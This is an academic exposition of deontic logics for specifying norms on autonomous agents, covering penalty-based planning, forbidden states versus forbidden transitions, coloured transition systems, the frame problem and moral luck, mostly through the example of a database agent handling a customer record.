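The planner has two modes. In non-emergency mode it minimises the total penalty and uses travel time only to break ties. In emergency mode it minimises travel time first, so any saving of time outweighs any number of ordinary penalties. On one trip across a small street grid, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points, by entering a "Do not enter" street and speeding on all four stretches of road. The non-emergency plan, which included a stop for a school bus, took 67 units and incurred no points.

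Some violations should be ruled out even in an emergency. Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise the penalty for endangering pedestrians or schoolchildren to 50 points and add a constraint that rejects any plan with such a penalty. If every plan would harm someone, the designer can replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise the harm.

They compared the system with a 2023 framework by Harders and Inclezan, whose "risky" mode searches for the shortest plan regardless of the rules. The test domains were the street grid and a nine-room building with locked doors, fires and contamination. The table gives the range of average solving times across scenarios and modes.

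| Test | With penalties | 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.15–0.42 seconds | 2.3–3.4 seconds |
| Traffic, 10 scenarios with six possible speeds | 3.6–5.5 seconds | 0.6–1.8 seconds |
| Traffic, 3 scenarios with eleven possible speeds | 12.6–18.6 seconds | 0.6–1.2 seconds |

Penalties made planning faster in the rooms example, which Tummala and Inclezan attribute to their simpler measures of plan quality. Planning was slower in the traffic example because the solver also had to optimise the car's speed on each stretch. They later reduced the longest planning times in traffic to about six seconds by again using the executability precondition, ignoring a rule whenever the car could not physically perform the action it mentions.

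The penalties affected which plans the agent chose. In one rooms scenario, the agent needed ten steps in non-emergency mode and three in emergency mode. In a traffic scenario with pedestrians at a crossing, the agent drove through without stopping in the 2023 framework's risky mode, but stopped under the new system even in emergency mode.

However, the new system's plan reached that crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. The speeding penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, and the model assigns the same travel time to every speed above 55 mph, so the planner ranked 65 mph and 85 mph equally on that stretch. The ban on endangering people did not rule out 85 mph either, because it covers failing to stop for pedestrians but not approaching them too fast.

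## Forbidden states and forbidden transitions

In PDeL, whether an action is forbidden depends only on whether V is true in the state where the action ends. This causes two problems. If an agent starts in a violation state, almost everything useful it could do may be forbidden. If it enters a violation state and then leaves, it may count as having done nothing wrong. The four-state database model, where V is true only in s4, has an example of each.

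### Violations that persist

Waiting in s4 and notifying the customer are both forbidden, since neither brings the data back. Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions*, give the example of a person with an overdue debt. By Meyer's definition, this person may not pay taxes, give flowers to a neighbour or even repay part of the debt, because some debt is still overdue after each of these actions. They call this result "simply not tenable".

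Labelled violation atoms identify the earlier breach behind such a prohibition, but they do not remove it. In 1994 Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa took the state before the action into account as well. Meyer lists their four operators:

| Operator | Definition | Effect of α | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| F⁻α | ¬V ∧ [α]V | causes a violation | delete in s1 |
| P~α | ¬V ∧ [α]¬V | causes no violation | back_up in s1 |
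| F~α | V ∧ [α]V | leaves a violation in place | wait in s4 |
| P⁺α | V ∧ [α]¬V | removes a violation | re_enter in s4 |

They call an action undesirable if it causes a violation, desirable if it removes one, and indifferent otherwise. Waiting in s4 is therefore indifferent, and deleting in s1 is undesirable. A designer who wants the agent to do no further harm can tell it to avoid only the actions that satisfy F⁻.

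As with F, the designer still has to check ⟨α⟩true separately, because deletion counts as removing the violation even in s4, where there is nothing to delete. An action that may or may not end in a violation satisfies none of the four operators. They also cannot distinguish a debtor who repays half the debt from one who spends the money on a car, because V is true before and after both actions.

### Bad steps on the way to a good state

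Under PDeL's law for sequences, P(α;β) ↔ ⟨α⟩Pβ, delete;re_enter is permitted in s1, no matter how bad the state in between is. Van der Meyden objected to this in 1996. In Meyer's retelling, the law implies that if one may open a door after killing the president, then one may kill the president and then open the door. The database case is milder, but the company has no copy of the data between the two steps, and the agent might never re-enter it.

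In the logic of van der Meyden, the designer marks transitions instead of states. A sequence is permitted only if every transition in it is permitted. Pucella and Weissman, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*, write its two operators as follows:

- Perm(α)φ: at least one way of doing α uses only permitted transitions and ends with φ true.
- FreePerm(α)φ: every way of doing α that ends with φ true uses only permitted transitions.

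Suppose the designer permits every transition in the database model except the deletion from s1. Perm(delete;re_enter)true is then false in s1, because the law for sequences is now Perm(α;β)φ ↔ Perm(α)Perm(β)φ, which requires the first part to be permitted too. Once the agent is in s4, it may re-enter the data or wait, because the designer has excluded neither transition. Marking transitions therefore deals with both of PDeL's problems.

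The designer can use the formula φ to limit a free choice to ways of reaching a particular result. In s1, FreePerm(delete ∪ back_up)true is false because one option is a forbidden deletion. But FreePerm(delete ∪ back_up)r is true, because backing up is permitted and is the only option that keeps the record.

Pucella and Weissman extend the logic with formulas about changes to the rules. Grant(ρ, σ)φ means that φ would be true if every transition from a state where ρ is true to a state where σ is true were permitted. Revoke(ρ, σ)φ means that φ would be true if none of those transitions were. The logic is decidable. They describe a university that checks before the thesis defence that students have completed their minor requirements. The university then moves this check to the preliminary exam, which students must pass before the defence. Each policy alone enforces the requirement, but a student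 who takes the exam under the old policy and defends under the new one escapes it. A designer could look for similar gaps before changing an agent's rules.

A permitted transition in this logic is just a pair of states. Re-entering lost data and importing them from an archive both lead from s4 to s1, so the designer cannot permit one and forbid the other.

Including the action's name in the transition solves that problem, but some rules concern whole sequences of actions. Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren discuss several in a paper in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). For example, drinking and then driving is forbidden, but driving and then drinking is not. Similarly, a father may give each of his twin daughters any amount of pocket money up to £10, but it seems wrong to give one £1 and the other £10.

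A designer can handle both cases by including more of the past in the states, though this makes the model larger. If a state records that the driver has been drinking, the designer can forbid the driving transition from that state and leave the others alone.

Forbidding transitions does not work for a third example, in which Eve may eat any finite number of pieces of an infinitely divided apple but not infinitely many. She may eat each piece regardless of what she has eaten before, so there is no transition to forbid. A rule that lets an agent postpone a backup for any finite time, but not forever, has the same structure. Ju and Nygren mark sequences of states as legal or illegal depending on what came before them. Even their logic cannot express the apple example, though it covers the daughters example, because its sequences are finite.

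### Colouring both states and transitions

A designer who marks only transitions cannot say that the customer's data ought to exist somewhere. Most bodies of rules include requirements on both actions and states. Kulicki and colleagues mention bans on smoking and copying, which concern actions, and a limit of four people in a lift, which concerns a state. Even criminal law, which supposedly deals only with acts, may prohibit the state of possessing a drug.

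d'Altan, Meyer and Wieringa, in *An integrated system for ought-to-be and ought-to-do constraints (extended abstract)*, point out that a designer who combines both kinds of norm and labels the violation atoms must also state how violations of the two kinds are connected.

Coloured transition systems can express norms on states and norms on transitions, and they connect the two. In 1996 Carmo and Jones distinguished ideal from sub-ideal states and transitions. Marek Sergot and Robert Craven later developed nC+, a language in which a designer describes a transition system and colours its states and transitions green (acceptable) or red (unacceptable). In the 2023 paper they worked with Piotr Kulicki and Robert Trypuz to write the norms as modal formulas instead, so designers can apply them to any labelled transition system.

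Their logic has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and transition formulas, which are true or false of a single transition. The transition formula "delete", for example, is true of every transition in which the agent deletes the record. In simplified notation, the main operators are:

| Expression | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0:F | transition formula | F is true in the state where the transition starts |
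| 1:F | transition formula | F is true in the state where it ends |
| all(φ) | state formula | every transition from the present state satisfies φ |
| some(φ) | state formula | at least one transition from the present state satisfies φ |
| □F | state formula | F is true in every state |

Two special atoms represent the colours: redₛ is true of red states and redₜ of red transitions. Whatever is not red is green. Meyer's F(delete) becomes all(delete → 1:redₛ), which means that every deletion from here ends in a red state. The new prohibition is all(delete → redₜ), which means that every deletion from here is itself red. Norms then take two general forms:

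- State norm: □(G → redₛ)
- Transition norm: □(F → all(φ → redₜ))

In the transition norm, F is the norm precondition. For the database, the designer can write:

- □((¬r ∧ ¬b) → redₛ)
- □(¬b → all(delete → redₜ))

A disk failure that destroys the only copy of a record leads to a red state, but it does not break the rule against deletion. An agent that backs up the record before deleting it breaks neither rule. The designer could not distinguish these cases with a single violation atom.

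In PDeL it was risky to move a norm's precondition into the description of an action. Here it makes no difference, because 0:¬b itself describes a transition. The second norm is equivalent to □all((0:¬b ∧ delete) → redₜ).

The dispute about not-α also largely disappears. The formula ¬re_enter is true of every transition in which the agent does not re-enter the data, and re-entering is obligatory when all such transitions are red. If the agent can import the data by a green transition, re-entering is no longer obligatory. These are the expected answers, but the logic obtains them by describing only single steps, and it cannot express the sequence α;β.

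The first database norm can be restated as the conditional "If the record is gone, there ought to be a backup." In s3 the record is gone, but it doesn't follow that there ought to be a backup, because in this logic that would mean every green state has a backup, and s1 is green without one. A transition norm, by contrast, applies separately in each state where its precondition is true. A state norm can therefore guide the agent's next step only if something connects the colours of states with the colours of transitions.

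### The green-green-green constraint

If the designer adopts only the state norm, s4 is red but the deletion that leads there from s1 is green. The agent would be allowed to bring about a situation that ought not to exist. Sergot and Craven ruled this out with the green-green-green constraint, by which a green transition from a green state must always end in a green state:

greenₛ → all(greenₜ → 1:greenₛ)

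It follows that any transition from a green state to a red one is red. In nC+ every coloured system had to satisfy this constraint. Kulicki and colleagues make it optional by leaving redₜ as it is and defining a second atom:

red†ₜ = redₜ ∨ (0:greenₛ ∧ 1:redₛ)

The green-green-green constraint forbids less than Meyer's definition does. Hjelmblom's *Norm-regulated Transition System Situations* classifies transitions by whether they make a condition true, keep it true, make it false or keep it false. If the condition is "the state is red", these are the four cases that Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa distinguished. Meyer's definition forbids transitions that make this condition true or keep it true, while the constraint forbids only those that make it true.

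The difference matters in an example from Kulicki and colleagues, where someone enters a room with the window open and the heating on. A transition norm against ending in such a state requires this person to act at once. A state norm with the green-green-green constraint forbids creating the situation but does not require anyone to end it.

Hjelmblom also points out that some combinations of prohibitions make no sense. There are sixteen ways to choose which of the four types of transition to forbid, and seven of them forbid every transition from some states. Two rules that are reasonable separately can combine to do this. If a storage policy forbids making a backup and a safety policy forbids leaving a record without one, the agent has no permitted transition from a state without a backup.

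Forbidding a state can also forbid actions that the designer did not expect to rule out. *(C+)++* (Sergot 2004), which presents an earlier version of the coloured approach, describes a republic where a child becomes a citizen at birth if either parent is a citizen. Suppose the republic does not permit the children of Adam and Eve to be citizens. If Adam or Eve is a citizen, they are not permitted to have a child, because the child would be a citizen at birth. However, forbidding a particular kind of birth does not forbid the child's citizenship, since there may be other ways to acquire it.

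The green-green-green constraint does not apply to transitions from red states, so an agent in s4 could wait forever without making a red transition. For cases like this, Kulicki and colleagues define a complementary constraint. A transition from one red state to another, or back to the same one, becomes red if the agent could have taken a green transition to a green state instead:

red‡ₜ = redₜ ∨ (0:redₛ ∧ 1:redₛ ∧ 0:some(greenₜ ∧ 1:greenₛ))

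The table shows the results for the database if the state norm is the only explicit norm.

| Transition | Meyer's definition | Green-green-green | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete, from s1 to s4 | red | red | green |
| re_enter, from s4 to s1 | green | green | green |
| wait in s4 | red | green | red |
| wait in s4 if re-entering is impossible | red | green | green |

If the designer counts a transition as red when either constraint makes it red, the result differs from Meyer's definition only in the last row, where an agent that cannot recover the data no longer does wrong by waiting. Kulicki and colleagues describe this combination as a corrected form of Meyer's rule.

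But the complement brings back part of the original problem. An agent in s4 that spends one step notifying the customer before it re-enters the data makes a red transition, because it could have re-entered the data immediately. Likewise, a debtor with enough money to clear the whole debt is forbidden to pay taxes first. Kulicki and colleagues accept that the complement may not suit every situation, especially one with several agents, but they consider the green-green-green constraint fundamental.

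When there are several agents, it can also be unclear whose step was wrong. If the model includes disk failures as transitions, the green-green-green constraint marks a failure that destroys the only copy as red, even though the agent did nothing. The earlier work by Sergot and Craven therefore uses separate colours for each agent. For example, a state in which one person has an unpaid debt can be red for that person and green for everyone else.

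### Working safely and finishing on time

A building contract specifies a result, while safety rules restrict how the builder may achieve it. In the example from Kulicki and colleagues, the builder starts before the deadline and can act safely or unsafely. Either way, the work may be finished or unfinished when the deadline arrives. An unsafe action can also end in an accident, with the work unfinished. There are three explicit norms:

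- □all(unsafe → redₜ)
- □((deadline_passed ∧ ¬work_done) → redₛ)
- □(accident → redₛ)

These make the starting state and the finished state green, and the other two red. The transitions have the following colours:

| Builder's action | State it ends in | Explicit norms only | With green-green-green |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | finished | green | green |
| safe | unfinished | green | red |
| unsafe | finished | red | red |
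| unsafe | unfinished | red | red |
| unsafe | accident | red | red |

An unsafe action that finishes the work on time is red even though it ends in a green state. PDeL could not express this with the same four states. Safe and unsafe actions can both end in the finished state, so neither would be forbidden unless the designer marked that state as a violation. The designer would have to split that state in two, one for work done safely and one for work done unsafely.

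With the green-green-green constraint, only one transition remains green. Kulicki and colleagues conclude that the builder is obliged to act safely and to finish the work. But the builder chooses only between safe and unsafe action. A builder who works safely and still misses the deadline has made a red transition, though they had no better option. This may be right for a contract, because missing a deadline is a breach however careful the builder was. Whether a prohibition should depend on an action's outcome is a separate question.

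The example also illustrates a stronger kind of obligation. An ordinary obligation, all(greenₜ → φ), means that every green transition satisfies φ, but some transitions that satisfy φ may be red. Ross's inference is therefore still valid: if the builder is obliged to act safely, the builder is obliged to act safely or cause an accident. A complete obligation is true only if φ describes the green transitions exactly:

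Obl φ = all(φ ↔ greenₜ)

An agent that satisfies a complete obligation also satisfies all the ordinary ones, so it avoids the mistake of following a derived obligation that is too weak. If the only norm is a ban on drinking while driving, the complete obligation is not to drink or not to drive. A person can satisfy it by giving up either activity or both.

### A debt that is too large to repay

Kulicki and colleagues' second example shows why constraints that connect states and transitions cannot replace explicit transition norms. A woman has £10,000 in cash and an overdue debt of £20,000. She can spend the cash on a car, leaving the debt unchanged, or pay off half the debt. The only norms so far are state norms that make every state with an overdue debt red.

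All three states in the model are then red. Meyer's definition forbids both of her options, including the repayment. The green-green-green constraint forbids neither, because she starts in a red state. The complement does not help, since nothing she can do leads to a green state. Most people would say that she ought to pay what she can, and for that the designer has to add a transition norm:

□((overdue_debt ∧ has_cash) → all(¬pay_debt → redₜ))

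Buying the car is now red and repaying half the debt is green. The norm doesn't mention cars, but the ban on buying one follows because, in this model, she cannot buy the car and make a payment in the same step.

However, the norm covers every step in which she has cash and makes no payment. In a larger model where she could also give flowers to a neighbour, giving them and doing nothing else would be a red transition, even if the flowers came from her own garden. Kulicki and colleagues called this kind of result untenable in Meyer's system. A narrower norm against spending money on anything but the debt would avoid it, but would also forbid her to pay her taxes unless the designer added an exception. The designer can use the colours to draw these distinctions but still has to decide which ones are needed.

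### From a list of norms to a colouring

Meyer and colleagues distinguish hard constraints on an information system from soft ones. One hard constraint is that a person's recorded age can never decrease. Their rule about returning library books is soft, because the system has to be able to represent a borrower who breaks it. A transition system without colours includes every possible step, so it contains only the hard constraints. The explicit norms then determine which of those steps are acceptable.

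The norms alone do not determine which states and transitions are red, because many colourings can satisfy the same norms. Every norm of the two general forms requires something to be red, so a colouring that makes everything red satisfies them all. Kulicki and colleagues therefore choose the most permissive colouring, in which a state or transition is red only if it is red in every colouring that satisfies the norms.

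There is always exactly one most permissive colouring that satisfies the norms. Given any two colourings that satisfy the norms, we can make a third whose red states and transitions are exactly those that are red in both. Any state or transition that a norm requires to be red is red in both original colourings, and therefore in the third, so the third also satisfies the norms. Combining all the colourings that satisfy the norms in this way gives the most permissive one.

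The argument assumes that the conditions in explicit norms may describe states and actions but not colours. Without this restriction, a norm could say "if waiting in s1 is not red, deleting there is red". The designer could satisfy it by making either transition red, and neither choice is more permissive than the other.

In the database, the two explicit norms make state s4 and the deletion transition from s1 red. Everything else is green. The designer no longer has to decide separately which states to leave unmarked.

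The designer could also drop the transition norm and rely on the state norm with the green-green-green constraint. The deletion from s1 would still be red in the sense of red†ₜ, because it leads from a green state to a red one. The original rule, "do not delete a record that has no backup", would then be an implied norm, because it follows from the explicit norms and the model.

Kulicki and colleagues say that the most permissive colouring also minimises the transitions that are red in this sense, but this is true only if the state colours are already fixed. Suppose the designer keeps only the state norm but also makes s1 red, which the norm allows. The deletion now starts from a red state, so the green-green-green constraint no longer applies to it and there are fewer red transitions. A program should therefore fix the state colours before applying the constraint.

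The most permissive colouring does not guarantee that the agent always has an acceptable option. The designer can detect states where it has none by checking whether some(greenₜ) is true in every state.

Kulicki and colleagues are working on norms that allow exceptions, with a priority order to settle conflicts. Under such norms, there may no longer be a single most permissive colouring, just as a set of default rules can have several extensions.

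Everything is green unless a norm makes it red, so the colouring also covers any transitions added when the agent acquires a new ability. Suppose a software update lets the agent erase backups. No norm mentions erasing, but erasing the backup in s3 leads to s4, so the green-green-green constraint makes that transition red. State norms can cover actions the designer never considered, provided the model contains the bad result. If the update instead lets the agent send a copy of the record to an outside company, neither r nor b changes, and the transition is green.

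## Prohibiting actions whose effects are unspecified

No norm on states described by r and b can forbid sending a copy of the record to an outside firm. Viewing the record raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. Suppose the agent gains an action called view, which it can perform in any state where the record exists, and the company adds a privacy rule that the agent may maintain the record but must not view it.

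### Actions that leave no trace

Viewing the record leads from s1 back to s1 and from s2 back to s2, so wherever the agent can view it, [view]V is true only if V is already true. V is false in s1 and s2, so Meyer's definition permits viewing in both. Waiting has the same transitions in those states, so [view]φ and [wait]φ have the same truth value there for every φ. Any way of marking states with V that forbids viewing in s1 or s2 therefore also forbids waiting there.

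The designer could keep the rule by putting V in s1 and s2 as well as s4. Every action in s1 then ends in a violation. In s2, a rule meant to protect the customer's privacy requires the agent to delete the record, because that is the only permitted action. Deletion leads to s3, where the agent may wait but may not restore the record.

Judging the whole course of an action instead of its end, as Ju and van Eijck do, does not help, because an agent that views the record passes only through states it would also pass through by waiting.

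The manner of an action often makes no difference to its effects either. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of letting a door slam, which is acceptable in a noisy factory but wrong in a library. The door ends up closed either way, so a planning program has no reason to represent the difference. They therefore attach "aspects" to the names of actions, so that close(door; {gently}) covers only gentle closings, while close(door; {}) covers all closings.

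Their system can forbid an action by name because it replaces states with situations. A situation is the sequence of actions performed since the start, so viewing and waiting lead to different situations even if neither changes the database. In their version of Forrester's gentle murder, the designer does not have to specify the effects of murder. A step gets rank 0 if it is not a murder, 1 if it is a gentle murder and 2 if it is any other murder. The ranks add up as the agent acts, so good actions cannot make up for earlier bad ones.

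Rules that refer to actions by name can still have unexpected results. Claßen and Delgrande combine the rule that one ought not to eat with one's hands with the rule that one ought to eat pizza with one's hands. Anyone who eats pizza breaks one of the two. Eating pizza by hand gets rank 1, while eating nothing gets rank 0. The system therefore steers the agent away from pizza, although neither rule forbids eating it. Claßen and Delgrande attribute this to the ranking method, which comes from reasoning about what is normal rather than what is right.

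### Recording the action or marking the transition

In a finite model, the designer can imitate situations with a history atom, which records that the agent has done something. Meyer's DONE is one such atom. Claßen and Delgrande use a similar one, Did, for rules about what to do before or after another action. Did is false at the start, and after each step it is true exactly when that step was an instance of the given action.

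For the privacy rule, let v mean "the agent's last step was to view the record", and let V be true when (¬r ∧ ¬b) ∨ v is true. States s1 and s2 now each need a copy in which v is true:

| State | r | b | v | V | Transitions from this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | true | false | false | false | back_up to s2; delete to s4; wait to s1; view to s1v |
| s1v | true | false | true | true | back_up to s2; delete to s4; wait to s1; view to s1v |
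| s2 | true | true | false | false | delete to s3; wait to s2; view to s2v |
| s2v | true | true | true | true | delete to s3; wait to s2; view to s2v |

In s1, [view]V is now true and [wait]V is false, as the designer wanted. But the violation lasts only one step. An agent that views the record and then waits returns to s1, so F(view;wait) is false. Under the four operators that Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa proposed in 1994, waiting in s1v even counts as removing a violation. Viewing the record again in s1v only leaves a violation in place, so an agent that avoided only new violations could keep viewing it after the first offence. Ju and van Eijck's definition correctly prohibits "view and then wait", because that sequence passes through s1v.

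Alternatively, v could mean "the agent has viewed the record at some time" and stay true after the first viewing. Meyer's definition would then forbid every action after that viewing, because the violation would never end. Permanent atoms also make the model grow faster. If the designer tracks ten actions, each original state may need 1,024 copies, one for every combination of actions the agent has and has not taken. Recording only the last step requires at most eleven copies, assuming one action per step.

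Marking the transition avoids these extra states:

□all(view → redₜ)

Kulicki and colleagues colour labelled transitions, not just pairs of states, so the view transition from s1 to s1 can be red while the wait transition from s1 to s1 is green.

The designer needs to know only an action's name to forbid viewing in this way, but the rule covers only the action with that name. If the agent can also export the record to a file and read the file, the designer must know about that route and forbid it separately. A state norm with an atom for "the agent knows what is in the record" would cover both routes, but the designer would have to work out which actions give the agent that knowledge.

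A red transition also leaves no trace in the state, so once the agent is back in s1, the model does not show whether the agent viewed the record or waited. To express a further rule such as "if you have viewed the record, tell the customer", the designer still needs a history atom.

### Actions without an effect axiom

In all these models the designer has listed every transition, so each formula is true or false in each state. For a larger system it is more practical to write effect axioms, such as r → [delete]¬r, and let a program work out what follows. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every model that satisfies the axioms.

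Suppose a software update adds an undocumented action called archive. The designer has defined V as ¬r ∧ ¬b and wants to know whether the agent may archive the record in s1. In one model that satisfies the axioms, archiving leaves the agent in s1, so [archive]V is false. In another, archiving moves the record out of the database and leads to s4, so [archive]V is true. The program can therefore prove neither [archive]V nor ⟨archive⟩¬V, although in each model exactly one is true in s1.

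In a complete model, an action that is not forbidden is weakly permitted. When the axioms are incomplete, however, failing to prove that an action is forbidden does not show that it is permitted. A program that lets the agent archive because it found no proof of F(archive) is wrongly treating the missing proof as permission.

#### The frame problem

Even familiar actions need more axioms than one might expect. The program cannot derive F(delete) in s1 from r → [delete]¬r. This axiom guarantees that the record will be gone, but V holds only if there is also no backup, and the axiom does not rule out the absurd possibility that deleting a record creates a backup. The designer has to add ¬b → [delete]¬b.

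John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the general difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. The problem is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without writing an axiom for every combination of action and atom. The original database has five actions and two atoms, so there are ten combinations. Only four involve a change, since back_up changes b, and delete, restore and re_enter change r. Each of the other six may need two axioms, one for when the atom is true beforehand and one for when it is false. A system with 100 actions and 1,000 atoms has 100,000 combinations.

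Claßen and Delgrande use a standard solution, the successor state axiom, which lists everything that can change one atom. In their example, a person is hungry after an action exactly if they were hungry before it and the action was not eating pizza. Two such axioms are enough for the original database:

- After any action, a backup exists exactly if the action was back_up or a backup existed before.
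- After any action, the record exists exactly if the action was restore or re_enter, or the record existed before and the action was not delete.

Other formalisms build persistence into the language. Sergot and Craven's *Logical Properties of Nonmonotonic Causal Theories and the Action Language C+* describes C+ as a notation for the effects of actions and the "inertia" of facts over time. Their coloured language nC+ extends it.

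The two database axioms work only if their lists are complete. Archiving is on neither list, so the program can now prove that archiving changes neither r nor b. In s1 the program therefore proves [archive]¬V and, if archiving is possible there, also ⟨archive⟩¬V. Archiving has gone from unknown to permitted, although the designer knows no more about it than before.

In s4, the same assumption has the opposite effect. V is true there and archiving is assumed to change nothing, so the program proves F(archive), even if archiving would in fact retrieve an old copy of the data. The assumption makes every undocumented action equivalent to waiting. That may be reasonable if the people who wrote the software also wrote the axioms, but it is much less so if the designer compiled the axioms from an incomplete manual.

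#### The ramification problem

Actions also have indirect effects. Suppose the software keeps each backup in a folder that belongs to the customer's account, and removes the folder when the account closes. If a stands for "the account is open", the designer writes [close]¬a for the direct effect of closing it. The general law □(b → a) means that a backup exists only while the account is open. Together, the two formulas imply that closing the account destroys the backup.

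But the successor state axiom for b does not list closing the account, so it implies that an existing backup survives the closure. The two conclusions are compatible only if the agent cannot close an account that has a backup. The program therefore proves b → [close]false, which makes closing the account both vacuously forbidden and vacuously safe.

If the designer forgets the general law, no clash reveals the mistake. The program then proves that closing the account in s3 is harmless, although it destroys the only copy of the data. The ramification problem is how to derive indirect effects without listing them for every action. Adding "close" to the list for b fixes this case, but the designer has to trace the indirect effect to know the list needs changing.

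#### The qualification problem

Backing up a record creates a backup unless the disk is full, the connection fails, the password has expired or something else goes wrong. The qualification problem is that no practical list of such conditions is complete. Claßen and Delgrande leave executability preconditions out of their system for simplicity.

How much an omission matters depends on the rule. If the designer forgets that the agent cannot delete anything while the database is read-only, the prohibition on deleting does no harm. But if the designer forgets that a backup can fail, the program proves [back_up;delete]¬V in s1, and an agent that follows this supposedly safe plan can destroy the only copy. The designer can avoid relying on the axiom by having the agent check that b is true before it deletes.

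#### Putting the burden on the unknown action

A designer who cannot find out what archiving does can forbid every action except those with documented effects. If each step contains only one action, the rule is:

□all(¬(back_up ∨ delete ∨ restore ∨ re_enter ∨ wait) → redₜ)

The usual norms still apply to the five listed actions. The designer has to know which actions the axioms describe properly, but doesn't need to know anything about the others. However, the agent is forbidden to use a harmless new action until someone has documented it.

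Kulicki and colleagues suggest another way to get this result: letting permissions act as exceptions to general prohibitions. Under reasonable restrictions, there is still only one most permissive colouring. They also consider dropping the assumption that everything is green unless a norm makes it red, and treating the two colours more symmetrically, but they suspect this has more theoretical than practical value. It could be useful in practice for undocumented actions, because if a transition could be neither red nor green, the program could report that nobody has yet judged archiving and ask for a decision.

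### Actions with uncertain effects

Sometimes the designer knows every possible outcome of an action but not which one will occur. Suppose the agent can purge temporary files, and the purge occasionally removes the record too. Purging leads from s1 to s1 or s4, and from s2 to s2 or s3. In s1, [purge]V is false because one outcome is harmless, so Meyer's definition permits purging.

The alternative definition, ⟨α⟩V, forbids purging in s1 because it may end in s4. It does not forbid purging in s2, where a backup survives either way. The designer can write the same rule as a transition norm, since Kulicki and colleagues allow preconditions to describe possible transitions:

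□(some(purge ∧ 1:(¬r ∧ ¬b)) → all(purge → redₜ))

This rule is sensible for purging, but applying ⟨α⟩V to every action would be too strict. If the model includes disk failures, the only copy of a record can disappear while the agent waits or makes a backup. The rule would then forbid everything the agent could do in s1, including making the backup, the one action that would make the data safer.

A designer who knows how likely the outcomes are can limit the prohibition to the larger risks. *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (Broersen, 2014) adds probabilities to stit logic. In simplified notation, [≥k]φ means the agent estimates that its current choice has a probability of at least k of bringing about φ. The estimate depends on what other agents, which can include nature, might do at the same time. In one example, another agent has three options, with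 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first agent's choice leads to φ only under the last two, its probability of bringing about φ is 0.4.

The table compares the three kinds of prohibition in s1, with a threshold of 1% and some invented probabilities of data loss.

| Forbidden if a violation ... | wait (1 in a million) | purge (1 in 1,000) | purge (1 in 20) | delete (certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
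| must follow | no | no | no | yes |
| has at least a 1% chance | no | no | yes | yes |
| may follow | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If every outcome in the model has a probability above zero, "must" and "may" are the two extremes of a single probability threshold. The threshold is 100% for "must" and low enough to include any risk for "may".

A threshold for single actions does not limit the total risk. If each purge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a record that has no backup, every purge falls below the 1% threshold. But over 1,000 independent purges, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. The designer also needs a limit on the risk over the whole period, which requires knowing how often the agent will purge.

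Broersen takes the estimate from the acting agent's beliefs, so an agent that wrongly thinks purging is safe does not break the rule by purging. For legal purposes, Broersen suggests comparing these beliefs with the risk a normal person would take, but leaves this for later work. The designer of the database agent could instead take a failure rate from tests of the software and build it into the model.

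Broersen also defines a prohibition on attempts, which needs no threshold. A choice is an attempt at φ if no alternative has a higher chance of bringing about φ and at least one has a lower chance. In s1, purging is not an attempt to destroy the data, because deleting the record is more likely to do so. But if the designer removes the delete action to make the agent safer, purging becomes the action most likely to destroy the data and so counts as an attempt, however small the risk. The definition identifies the most dangerous option available, which the designer should not necessarily forbid.

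### Rules that name the bad outcome

A designer who does not know how likely data loss is might put the outcome into the rule: "Do not purge if doing so destroys the customer's data." Kulicki and colleagues show how to write such a norm, using the hypothetical rule that an unsafe action is forbidden if it leads to an accident. For the database it becomes:

□all((purge ∧ 1:(¬r ∧ ¬b)) → redₜ)

A purge that leads from s1 to s4 is now red, and one from s1 back to s1 is green. The designer only has to know which outcome is bad, not how likely it is or whether purging can cause it.

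The agent chooses whether to purge but does not choose the outcome. Whether it may purge in s1 depends on that outcome, so the agent cannot tell beforehand whether purging is permitted. Two agents could make the same decision for the same reasons, yet only one of them break the rule because their outcomes differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls this resultant luck, or "luck in the way things turn out". It is one of four kinds that Thomas Nagel distinguished. In the standard examples, two drivers or two would-be murderers have the same intentions and plans, but only one kills someone. If it is correct to judge them differently, there is resultant moral luck.

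Kulicki and colleagues mention "absence of moral luck" as a principle that a good set of norms might have to satisfy, though they do not settle whether norms should depend on outcomes. For a single agent, the principle requires all transitions from the same state by the same action to have the same colour. The norm that names the outcome breaks it by marking only the unlucky purge red. The state norm against data loss, combined with the green-green-green constraint, does the same. The builder who works safely but misses the deadline is another example of moral luck.

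Broersen argues that moral luck does not exist and that people believe in it because they confuse morality with law. In Broersen's example, a man drinks ten beers and drives home carefully, knowing that he is taking a risk. In one version, the police stop him after a kilometre and he pays a €300 fine. In the other, he hits and kills someone after a kilometre, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. His decision and the risk he took are the same in both.

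Broersen writes the moral and legal prohibitions on taking a risk of at least k as different formulas. Each applies to every choice open to the agent:

- Moral: [≥k]φ → [≥1]V
- Legal: [≥k]φ → [≥1](φ → V)

Under the moral prohibition, a choice that is too risky always ends in a violation, even if the driver gets home without incident, whereas under the legal prohibition it does so only if the bad outcome, φ, occurs. Broersen explains the legal version partly by noting that courts cannot see what risk a driver thought he was taking, so the outcome will always influence their judgment.

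Broersen then shortens the legal formula to [≥1]φ → [≥1]V and calls the two equivalent. The longer formula implies the shorter one, because a choice that is certain to bring about φ also has at least a chance k of doing so. But the converse is false. Broersen's driver estimates the chance of hitting someone at 0.1, so [≥1]φ is false and no violation follows from the shorter formula, even if he kills a pedestrian. A designer should use the longer formula.

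The table shows how the different rules treat a purge in s1 and what the designer has to know to apply them.

| Purging is forbidden ... | s1 to s1 | s1 to s4 | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| if it must destroy the data | green | green | every possible effect |
| if it may destroy the data | red | red | every possible effect |
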